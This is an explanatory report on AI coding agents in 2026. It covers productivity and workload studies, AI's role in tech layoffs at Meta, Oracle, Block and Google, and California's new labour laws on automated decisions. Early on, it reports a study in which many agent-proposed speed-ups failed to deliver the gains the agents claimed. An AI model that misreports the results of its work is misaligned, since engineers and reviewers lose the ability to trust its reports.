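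A merged change can also fail to do what it was meant to do. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered what the agent had claimed and three fell short. The other nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. The sample is small and covers only one kind of change, but it gives engineers a good reason to check an agent's claims as well as its code.

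Quality depends on the tool too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the work of five coding agents with human work from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, while changes by GitHub's Copilot received the most human reviews and requests for correction. These products have since changed, but the differences between them are a reason to let engineers choose their tools.

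### How much of Google's code AI writes

AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. Human developers reviewed the code. Google also said that engineers working with AI agents had finished one complex migration of existing code to a new system six times faster than they could have a year earlier.

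An engineer whose agent writes three-quarters of the code saves less than three-quarters of the working week, because someone still has to describe the task, follow the agent's progress and check the result. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

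Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had automated parts of the company's AI research and development but had not significantly sped it up overall. The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but AI may have been doing much of the work without yet changing the overall pace, or the pace may have picked up during the autumn.

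Faster coding may not speed up a whole project if the code then has to wait for other steps. A Google employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code but that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing and human review. Colleagues shared a meme in which a cheerful Barbie submits huge AI-written changes and a grim Oppenheimer has to review them. Google has publicly acknowledged the problem. Lee Boonstra, a software engineer in its Office of the CTO, produced an enormous pull request after days of work on a new feature. Boonstra (2026) wrote that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

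### More to review and fewer breaks

In the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, report that employees using AI at an American technology company worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day. From April to December 2025, they observed staff at the company of about 200 people in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 long interviews in engineering, design, operations and other departments.

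Much of the extra work began as something people wanted to try. Product managers and designers started to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Employees sent prompts during lunch or meetings, or just before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Some ran several agents at once and switched between them. As people worked faster, they came to expect the same speed from each other, often without a manager asking for it. One engineer had hoped AI would mean less work, but said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

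Some of this work fell to engineers. When designers and product managers wrote code with AI, engineers had to review and correct it, coach the people who wrote it and sometimes finish the job. Much of this happened in chat threads and quick conversations at desks, where a manager would hardly notice it. A designer could honestly report that AI had saved days of waiting for an engineer, even if an engineer had spent an afternoon on the designer's code.

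Even people who write their own code may give reviewers more to read. In the 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code, relative to how long the task was expected to take, when they could use AI. Reviewers had to read this extra code, although Becker and colleagues did not find clear evidence that it explained the slowdown.

The Berkeley study is good evidence of how AI can make a job busier, but it cannot show how often this happens. It covers one small company and does not compare it with a similar company that didn't use AI. Ye and Ranganathan described the research while it was still in progress, and did not report how many hours AI had added. Staff may also have felt differently at different times. Ye told Counts, in an interview for Berkeley's business school, that people spoke of momentum when they described using the tools, but of feeling busier and more stretched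 when they looked back on their work as a whole.

Fear of a bad rating or a layoff can also keep people at work late, so long hours at a company with an AI mandate do not by themselves show that AI is the cause.

### Required use and chosen use

The Berkeley company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, and its employees still became busier. A mandate could make this worse by adding a usage target to the other demands on people's time, but the study cannot show whether it does.

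The METR trials did not test compulsory use either. Becker and colleagues let developers work without AI whenever they expected it not to help, and the developers did so in about 16 per cent of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers checked. One comparison hints at the effect of forced use, though it is weak because the trial had only 16 participants. Developers who said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment were slowed down about as much as the rest.

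The more direct evidence on mandates comes from the two Chinese companies discussed earlier. At one, a temporary requirement won sales staff over to a tool, while at the other, a high quota led to many useless queries. Both tools were much simpler than a coding agent.

Even so, required use probably saves less time per task than chosen use, because engineers who are free to choose will mostly use an agent where they think it helps. A usage target pushes them to use it on their other tasks too, where they expect it to help less or even slow them down. The main exception is an engineer who gave up on a good tool too soon, which Tobi Lütke worried about at Shopify.

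### What happens to the time saved

A tool can speed up coding considerably but save much less of the whole week. Suppose engineers spend 30 per cent of a 40-hour week writing code. If a coding agent halves that time, it saves 15 per cent of the week. If checking the agent's work takes an extra 5 per cent of the week, the net saving is 10 per cent, or four hours.

| Part of the week | Without the agent | With the agent |
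|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Extra review | – | 2 hours |
| Everything else | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 36 hours |

If the extra review took six hours instead of two, the firm would save no time, even though its engineers still wrote code twice as fast. A manager who looked only at coding speed would not notice.

The average can also hide an uneven split of the reviewing. Suppose that the firm has 100 engineers and that 20 senior ones do all 200 hours of extra review each week, or 10 hours each. Every engineer saves six hours on coding, so the senior engineers each have four hours more work than before, while the other 80 each have six hours less. The firm as a whole still saves 10 per cent, so its executives could accurately report that AI had made the staff more productive even if its most experienced engineers were right to complain that it had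 added to their load.

With a 10 per cent saving, the firm could do the same work with 90 people. It could also keep all 100 and do about 11 per cent more work (100/90 ≈ 1.11), if it has customers for the extra output. Or it could keep the same staff and output and shorten everyone's week by four hours. The employer chooses among these options.

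## Did AI cause the layoffs?

AI contributed to many of the 2026 layoffs, but there is good evidence that it had taken over the work in only a few kinds of job. More often, companies cut staff because they expected AI to do the work later, or because they were spending so much on it. Some would probably have cut jobs anyway.

### How many jobs went

Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026. Its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026) put severance at $1.18 billion, or nearly $150,000 per person. The company also closed 6,000 vacancies, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

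Oracle's workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May, as Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) reported from the company's annual filing. The 21,000 is the net fall in headcount, not the number of layoffs, as the headline has it. Resignations add to the fall and hiring reduces it, so Oracle could have dismissed more or fewer people than that. Google made much smaller cuts in 2026, dismissing hundreds of people and offering a round of voluntary exit packages.

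In mid-June 2026, one count of layoffs across the tech industry stood at about 108,000 and another at more than 150,000. The lower figure is consistent with the count from the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, which had passed 92,000 by the end of April and 119,800 by late June, according to TelecomLive's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs as AI push reshapes company* (2026). The higher one probably comes from a tracker that defines a tech company or a layoff more broadly. For example, the tracker TrueUp includes cuts that companies have announced but not completed, according to *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026). Uncertainty about a single company can also change a total considerably. Estimates of how many Oracle employees received a March email telling them it was their last day ranged from 10,000 to 30,000.

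Later totals come from Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), Gonzales, and Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work, produces the *Challenger Report* count each month.

| Tracker | Counted up to | Tech jobs cut in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | Late June | more than 119,800 | 196 tech companies |
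| Layoffs.fyi | Early September | 123,305 | 289 tech companies worldwide |
| TrueUp | 23 October | 196,349 | Announced cuts at tech companies, in any type of job |
| Challenger | End of November | 178,450 | Cuts announced by US-based tech employers |

Layoffs.fyi and Challenger both show more tech job cuts than in 2025. Challenger counted 16 per cent more in tech, while announced cuts across the whole US economy fell by 41 per cent, so tech workers had reason to think that something specific to their industry was happening.

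### Layoff notices in the Bay Area

California requires larger employers to notify the state of mass layoffs. Joint Venture Silicon Valley, a think tank, used these notices to count 7,295 tech layoffs in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties in the first half of 2026, only 9 per cent fewer than in all of 2025. Meta accounted for about 3,382 of them, or 46 per cent. Danny Wessler, who did the analysis, told San José Spotlight (2026) that the figure is almost certainly too low, because the notices cover only layoffs of 50 or more people at companies with at least 75 employees.

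KALW (2026) reported more than 10,000 tech layoffs across the Bay Area by late June, over twice as many as a year earlier. A figure of more than 14,500 Bay Area tech workers laid off "in the year to June" is plausible for the 12 months from July 2025, but not for the first half of 2026 alone. The property data company CoStar (2026) found notices of 13,849 job cuts in that half across all industries in San Francisco, San Jose and the East Bay, with 4,459 in the first quarter and 9,390 in the second.

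### The reasons employers gave

Challenger also records employers' stated reasons for job cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 planned cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Not all of these cuts were in tech, but even if they had been, employers would have given another reason for at least a fifth of the tech cuts.

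The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. AI did not improve enough in a month to explain that jump, which mostly reflects when a few large companies made announcements. Some of those announcements covered plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Employers blamed economic conditions for a third of November's cuts and AI for 28 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

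A company that cites AI may mean one of several things, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What should be visible if it is right | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Particular tasks have passed to AI, and the service continues | Salesforce's customer support |
| The employer expects AI to do the work | Cuts come before the tools have proved themselves | Block |
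| The employer needs money for AI | A profitable company cuts staff while its spending on data centres soars | Meta |
| The employer hired too many people, or wants lower costs | Cuts began before AI could do the work, or would make sense without it | Google in 2023 |

Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast recommend that employers who cite AI as a reason for layoffs specify which work AI is changing, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Few of the large tech companies did this.

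### Work that AI already did

Salesforce, which sells business software, came closest to showing that AI caused its layoffs. It laid off 4,000 customer support workers and said that AI now handled half of the work, according to an AFP news agency article in Daily Sabah. Support is well suited to automation because customers ask many of the same questions and a company can count how many AI resolves without human help. However, Salesforce also sells AI agents for customer service, so its layoffs help to advertise the product. The figure also doesn't measure how satisfied customers were with the answers.

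The case that AI caused the layoffs is weaker for software engineers. People still contributed to most code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026, and Meta's agents had reportedly fallen short of its executives' plans. AI was certainly doing much of these engineers' coding, but that is different from doing the whole job of those who were laid off.

### Cuts made in expectation

Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, made the boldest claim about AI. In February 2026 he announced that Block would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote in a letter to shareholders quoted by Kurtenbach (2026). His claim is hard to check because it is about the company as a whole. There will be better evidence in a few years, when it is clear whether Block has kept its products running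 and growing without rehiring most of those people.

Block also had older problems, which explain why it cut jobs, though its confidence in AI helps explain why it cut so many. It had been restructuring since 2024 as its share price lagged, and had cut jobs repeatedly, often after annual performance reviews, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). But Dorsey was probably sincere about AI. Block had invested heavily in AI tools and built its own, Goose, and a company that only wanted to reduce costs would rarely remove nearly half its staff at once.

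Oracle was vaguer, attributing part of its workforce reduction to "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations" and warning that more reductions might follow, according to Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring*. Companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors in an annual filing, so the filing's statement deserves more weight than a remark at a conference. But Oracle also listed management and product changes, performance issues and shifts in strategy (Cyprus Mail, 2026), and did not estimate how many jobs it cut for each reason.

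### Salaries or data centres

Meta's executives told staff that they were cutting jobs to help pay for AI. In an April memo, Janelle Gale, the company's head of people, wrote that the layoffs would help to "offset the other investments we're making". A week later, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that the company had two main costs, computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. He said that "getting everyone internally to use AI tools" was not driving the layoffs, according to Paul, who covered the meeting for Reuters.

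Meta's accounts fit this explanation. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue rose by 28 per cent from a year earlier, to $60.8 billion, so it was not short of customers. But its capital spending, much of which goes on data centres and their equipment, rose from about $17 billion to $31 billion. That left Meta with $784 million of the cash from its operations, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that capital spending in the third quarter was again nearly double that of a year earlier.

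The layoffs could pay for only a small part of Meta's capital spending. If each employee cost Meta $500,000 a year in salary, shares and overheads, dismissing 8,000 people would save $4 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of the $130 billion to $145 billion it planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Including the 6,000 vacancies would raise the saving to $7 billion, about 5 per cent. Still, $4 billion a year is $1 billion a quarter, more than the cash Meta had left in the second quarter. The cuts could therefore visibly improve that figure, which investors were watching.

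Meta also had other ways to find the money. It raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt that quarter and held $90 billion in cash and securities. Zuckerberg was describing a choice about how to balance the company's spending, not an emergency.

His account is also incomplete. He told staff that the layoffs had nothing to do with reorganising teams around AI. But less than three weeks later, Gale wrote in a memo about the same layoffs that many leaders had used "AI native design principles" to plan their organisations, and that these could now work with smaller teams. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) also reported plans to remove managerial posts. Project OT had explored much smaller teams too. Meta may have cut jobs because it needed savings, while its expectations of AI influenced how many it cut and where.

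Oracle faced similar pressure from investors, who were worried about its heavy spending on AI infrastructure and its falling cash flow, according to RTTNews (2026). The Next Web's *Oracle's workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) reported that the company presented the cuts as moving money from older operations into cloud computing and AI. The layoffs were therefore connected to AI through Oracle's spending on it, and employees would not have changed the company's need for cash by using AI tools more skilfully.

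### Overhiring and AI-washing

Many tech companies hired quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were living and working online, and later decided that they had hired too many people. This is most likely why Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023. ChatGPT was less than two months old and coding agents were not yet in ordinary use, so AI could hardly have been doing their work. Joint Venture Silicon Valley counted 14,501 tech layoffs in its two counties in 2023, about twice as many as in the first half of 2026, so tech companies can evidently make cuts this large without AI.

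Russell Hancock, who heads Joint Venture, thought pandemic hiring was still one cause of the 2026 layoffs, along with AI. That explanation seems weaker by 2026, because companies had already had three years to correct their overhiring. Meta, for example, cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. If it still had too many people in 2026, it had probably either hired them since or decided it needed fewer.

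Critics call it AI-washing when a company blames AI for layoffs that have other causes. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has used the term. Most speakers at HumanX, an AI industry conference in San Francisco in April 2026, also dismissed AI as a pretext for job cuts, though they predicted that it would soon disrupt work. They had an interest in dismissing it, since companies that sell AI do not want the public to blame their products for unemployment. But Altman's interests are mixed, because the claim that AI can replace thousands of employees also helps to sell it.

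Employers can gain from AI-washing. Block's shares rose by more than 20 per cent in early trading after Dorsey's announcement. Investors may just have liked the lower costs, but a chief executive who presents a layoff as a bet on new technology sounds more capable than one who admits hiring badly. Executives may also have a reason to play AI down. Dorsey was writing to shareholders, who might welcome a company that needed fewer people, while Zuckerberg was speaking to employees whom Meta was pressing to use AI and whose computer use it was recording. Each gave the explanation that suited his audience, so judging whether AI caused the layoffs also requires evidence such as Meta's accounts and Block's earlier restructuring.

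Google has not attributed its cuts to AI, so the charge of AI-washing does not apply to it, but AI could still have been a cause. Like Meta, Alphabet was profitable and investing heavily in AI, but there is no public record of Google's executives making the same trade-off between salaries and data centres. The employees who signed the job security petition were complaining partly about the lack of explanation for the cuts.

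### Should faster engineers mean fewer engineers?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has argued that if AI makes engineers more productive, companies should use them to do more. This is one of the possible uses of saved time in the staffing arithmetic above. His argument makes most sense for a company with many products it wants to build. It is less convincing for one that spends its extra money on computing or whose customers don't want more software. Meta chose to reduce its headcount even though its revenue was growing by more than 25% a year.

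Nearly 200 economists warned in a July 2026 letter that AI could displace workers rapidly. Their warning does not conflict with the view that companies exaggerated AI's role in the layoffs so far. The economists were concerned about what might happen to workers if companies did not act as Hassabis argued they should.

Overall unemployment had not risen sharply by late 2026. The US rate was 4.1 per cent in October, and Silicon Valley's was 3.9 per cent in June. Hancock concluded from the local figure that most laid-off workers "land on their feet". That may be true, but the unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work and classes those who took much worse jobs as employed. It also covers too many occupations to show what was happening to software engineers.

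### What the employment studies found

Economists have tried to answer the question without relying on employers' explanations. They compare occupations by how "exposed" they are to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. If AI is reducing employment, the number of jobs in exposed occupations such as software development should be falling relative to less exposed ones.

The strongest evidence that this has happened to young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of employees. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, with no similar fall among older developers.

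To allow for the effect of a slump in the tech industry, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers more and less exposed to AI at the same company at the same time, so a cutback that affected all of a company's young staff equally would not count. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations still fell by 13 per cent relative to those in the least exposed, and the result held when they left out tech companies. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with their own work.

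This method cannot rule out every other cause. A company that had hired too many junior programmers but not too many junior accountants would show the same pattern. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and a US tax change that took effect that year made software development more expensive. The decline also began before AI tools could do much of a junior developer's job. According to Daily Sabah, the investment fund SignalFire similarly found that large US tech companies' hiring of people with less than a year's experience fell by half between 2019 and 2024, but much of that period came before ChatGPT.

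In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard University used CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 US companies to compare employers that had adopted generative AI with those that had not. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, while senior employment did not. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer junior people, rather than because they dismissed more.

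The difference between reduced hiring and layoffs matters for the workers' complaint. If AI mostly reduces hiring, it first harms graduates who never get a job, and they have no employer to protest against. But a fall in hiring is not evidence that AI caused a company to lay off existing staff.

Other studies found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had not measurably changed either, and the results ruled out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had when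 computers and the internet spread.

These findings and the Stanford one can both be true. Software developers are about one in a hundred US workers, and the youngest are a small part of that group, so they could lose many jobs without visibly changing the national mix of jobs. Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones, and the Danish workers were using chat assistants, before coding agents became common. None of these 2025 studies could measure how the much stronger agents of 2026 affected employment.

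The surveys by Hartley and colleagues, who saw no matching rise in layoffs, are more recent but end in March 2026, before the cuts at Meta. In December 2026, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported that research had found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but that large companies that had adopted AI had relatively more layoffs and that people early in their careers were more affected. A large company under pressure to cut costs has reasons both to adopt AI and to lay people off, so the higher layoff rate does not prove that AI was responsible.

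AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in software, though it probably does not account for all of the 20 per cent fall. The evidence that it had directly displaced experienced engineers by mid-2026 is much weaker.

### Did using AI affect who was dismissed?

Even if AI did not cause a layoff, an employer could use records of AI use to decide whom to lay off. Twenty-six Meta employees claim Meta did this in May. They sued the company in federal court in Oakland, California, on 13 July 2026 (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). All 26 had taken protected leave, mostly for medical reasons, pregnancy or family care, and had asked for or received adjustments for a disability.

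According to the complaint, Meta chose whom to dismiss with the help of internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, performance rankings produced partly by algorithms, and dashboards showing how many AI tokens each person had used. The employees argue that people on leave cannot build up such scores and that Meta failed to allow for this. They say this made people who had taken leave more likely to lose their jobs, and affected women more than men because women take more leave for pregnancy and caregiving.

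A token count could have this effect if it ignored time on leave. Suppose two engineers each use 10 million tokens per month of work, but one is on leave for four of the six months the company examines. Her total is 20 million and her colleague's is 60 million. A manager who compares the totals will think she uses AI a third as much, although the two work in the same way. Dividing each total by the months worked would remove the difference.

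Meta replied that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made its decisions about staff. This does not settle whether those people looked at token counts, which Meta did collect. No court had tested the employees' allegation when they filed it. Token use was only one of several measures they listed, so it may have had little influence even if they are right.

The lawsuit is about leave and disability, and the employees do not claim that Meta dismissed them for refusing to use AI. But if managers relied on token counts, an engineer who was at work and chose to write code by hand would have had the same low score as someone on leave, without the legal protection that person has.

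## What could workers do about the pressure, and what did they obtain?

A California engineer who refuses to use AI because she works better without it has little legal protection. Workers can do more by acting together, and more of them tried to in 2026. They won new state limits on automated dismissal, and Google offered many of its staff money to leave, but neither stops an employer from requiring AI use.

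### Can a California employer require AI use?

California's Labor Code presumes that a job with no fixed term is "at will", so either side can end it at any time for almost any reason. Employers can also generally decide which tools their staff use. A company can therefore order its engineers to use a coding agent and dismiss those who refuse, unless it has promised otherwise in a contract or the dismissal breaks another law.

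Discrimination law is one limit on the pressure to use AI. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act protects employees from discrimination on grounds such as age, disability and religion, and requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. A blind engineer whose screen reader does not work with the required AI tool could ask for a different tool, and her employer would have to discuss the request in good faith. Since October 2025, state rules against discrimination have also covered automated systems that help make personnel decisions (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The employees suing Meta allege that it scored people on AI use without allowing for medical leave. A company that did this might have to defend itself under such rules.

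California's law on retaliation also bars employers from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, or for refusing to take part in one. An engineer can therefore refuse to paste patients' records into a chat assistant if doing so would break privacy law, but cannot rely on this rule to refuse the assistant merely because it seems to write bad code.

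The broadest protection is the federal National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The Act does not cover supervisors, which may exclude some team leaders, and it usually does not protect one person complaining only for themselves.

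| Response to an AI mandate | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| One engineer refuses because she dislikes the tool | The employer can dismiss her |
| A disabled engineer asks for a different tool | The employer must consider it and make a reasonable adjustment |
| Colleagues sign a petition against a usage target | Federal law protects them from punishment |
| Colleagues stop work altogether in protest | The employer cannot fire them for striking, but can usually hire permanent replacements |
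| Colleagues keep working but jointly refuse to use the tool | The employer can usually discipline them |

In the last row, workers stay on the payroll but refuse part of their work. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, and the courts generally treat this as a partial strike, which the Act does not protect. So having everyone quietly go back to writing code by hand is the most direct way to defeat an AI mandate, but also among the riskiest legally. It would work only if so many people joined in that the company could not realistically discipline them.

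### What a recognised union can do

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) can organise petitions and rallies under this law, but it cannot make Google negotiate. An employer has to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions only with a union chosen by a majority of a defined group of employees, usually in an election run by the Board. The AWU represents a small minority of Google's staff and has no general contract with the company. *How to Seize the Means of Tech Production* (Lansing, 2026) describes Alphabet's workers as unionised, which is true of the AWU's members, but their membership does not oblige Google to meet them.

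A certified union could insist on negotiating over whether AI use affects ratings and what happens to someone who misses a target. Google would generally have to bargain before changing those terms. The law requires both sides to negotiate in good faith, but it does not require them to agree.

The AWU could seek recognition for a smaller group of Alphabet workers with common interests, such as the engineers in one office, without winning a majority of the entire workforce. Bansal reports that in 2019 software engineers at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh formed the first recognised majority union of their profession in the United States. The largest tech unions today are not at Silicon Valley technology companies. They are the New York Times Tech Guild, with more than 700 members, and a group of about 2,100 tech workers at the University of California who joined an existing union of university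 staff. Two of the university's workers describe how they did this in *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (Jacobin, 2026).

The clearest contractual limit on an AI mandate comes from Hollywood. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the studios, a screenwriter could use AI with the company's consent, but the company could not require it. The Guild won this after a strike of nearly five months, and the studios could not easily replace its members. In the same year, ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, agreed to tell its union when AI might affect members' work and to bargain over it on request. That gives workers a say but leaves the company free to adopt the tools. A large software employer would probably find these terms easier to accept than the screenwriters' right to refuse.

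Some workers are also seeking contracts that limit layoffs. San José Spotlight (2026) reported in September that public unions in San José wanted the city to guarantee that it would not use new AI tools to cut jobs, and that this demand was a main sticking point in their contract talks. Google's employees made a narrower request in July, for severance and a chance to leave voluntarily, but they had no recognised union to negotiate for them.

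### Newsom's order on AI and jobs

On 21 May 2026, the day after the Meta layoffs, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare for job losses caused by AI. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026) lists studies of severance standards, employment insurance, job training and employee ownership. The order set deadlines for the agencies but not for companies. The law firm Akin Gump advised employers in *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) that the order did not have the force of law. CDF Labor Law (2026), also a law firm, found no immediate requirements for private employers.

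The part of the order closest to the workers' complaint gave the state's labour agency until 15 October to review how unions and employers bargain over new technology, including how workers get a say in its adoption. The agency also had until mid-November to suggest changes to California's layoff notice law and to review severance. These studies might eventually lead to rules on AI mandates, but the order itself puts no new limits on employers' freedom to require AI use.

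The state acted more quickly on data. By late June it had launched a public dashboard of job loss trends related to AI, built with University of California researchers (Meberg, 2026, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI*). The order directed officials to build it from unemployment insurance records. These records can show which industries people are losing jobs in, but not whether AI took over their work.

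### Senate Bill 947

Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. HR Dive reported that he had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (2026), called the new bill the first of its kind in the country.

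The enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement about people. Employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss anyone based only on such a system. If an employer relies mainly on one, a person must check its output against supporting evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's own work, and the employer cannot use output that the evidence does not support. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The law also forbids employers to use these systems to break employment or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as disability, or to predict which workers will exercise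 their legal rights and act against them for it.

None of this prevents an AI mandate, because the law restricts how an employer uses software to judge its staff, not what it can ask them to do. A company could still require every engineer to use a coding agent, set a weekly target and dismiss someone for missing it, as long as a manager made the decision.

The law might help an engineer whose employer uses software to select people for dismissal by their AI use. But it excludes databases and other compilations of data, so a plain dashboard of token counts may not qualify as an automated decision system. A program that turned those counts into a score and recommended whom to dismiss probably would. Even then, the person reviewing the recommendation could rely on the same data that produced it, and so would catch an incorrect count but not notice that token use was a poor measure of the engineer's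 work. The law also requires human review and notice only for discipline and dismissal, while employers have mostly enforced AI use through ratings, bonuses and promotion.

Enforcement is fairly weak. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against an employer, but the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that right. However, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not mainly rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees who cannot see how the company's software works.

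### The other new laws

A companion law, Senate Bill 951, is more relevant to the dispute over the causes of layoffs. It will require employers to disclose in their advance notices when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the 60-day notice period, the penalties and the size of layoff covered stay the same. The duty applies only where the technology "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses by replacing or automating the jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A company like Salesforce, which said AI had taken over half of its customer support work, would probably have to disclose that. Meta might not, if it said it was cutting salary costs to help pay for data centres. The notices will give researchers better evidence than press statements do,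 but employers will still be describing their own motives.

Newsom also signed two surveillance laws, one restricting tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and one generally banning monitoring in workplace bathrooms. As Xinhua describes them, neither would have stopped Meta from recording its employees' keystrokes.

The unions had more influence over these laws than over any tech company. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that they obtained seven of the nine AI bills they wanted, after telling Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. The Communications Workers of America, the AWU's parent union, was among the sponsors of the nine bills. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Its concern about costs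 has some merit, because from July 2027 a company that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss people will need someone to check each decision, even if the software works well.

Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called the laws a breakthrough but thought much remained to be done. She told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there had been "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. Discrimination rules were already in force, so this slightly overstates the gap, but it fairly describes how freely employers could count and rank their staff's AI use.

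### Google's response and the exit packages

Google's public reply to the July petition did not address its contents. A spokesperson told KALW that the company was aware of the activity on its campus and respected people's right "to voice their opinions freely and gather safely". The union had asked for a response within two weeks. Google has not publicly promised the minimum severance or the change to ratings that the petitioners asked for.

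The AWU can point to one apparent concession. It told reporters that voluntary exit packages had become available to more than 70,000 Google workers since its campaign began, and TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) presented the packages as a benefit the campaign had secured. The figure comes only from the union. It counts workers who could apply for a package, not those who took one, and it may count some workers twice if Google made offers to the same team in different rounds. If there is no double counting, the figure equals about 37 per cent of Alphabet's worldwide workforce.

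The campaign plausibly helped. Employees had asked for voluntary departures in an open letter in March 2023, and the company later adopted roughly that method. TechSpot put Alphabet's total layoffs since the start of 2023 at more than 14,000, of which 12,000 came in the January 2023 round, as one would expect if Google had since relied more on volunteers. Executives who knew that thousands of employees had signed a petition would also have had a reason to avoid another sudden mass layoff.

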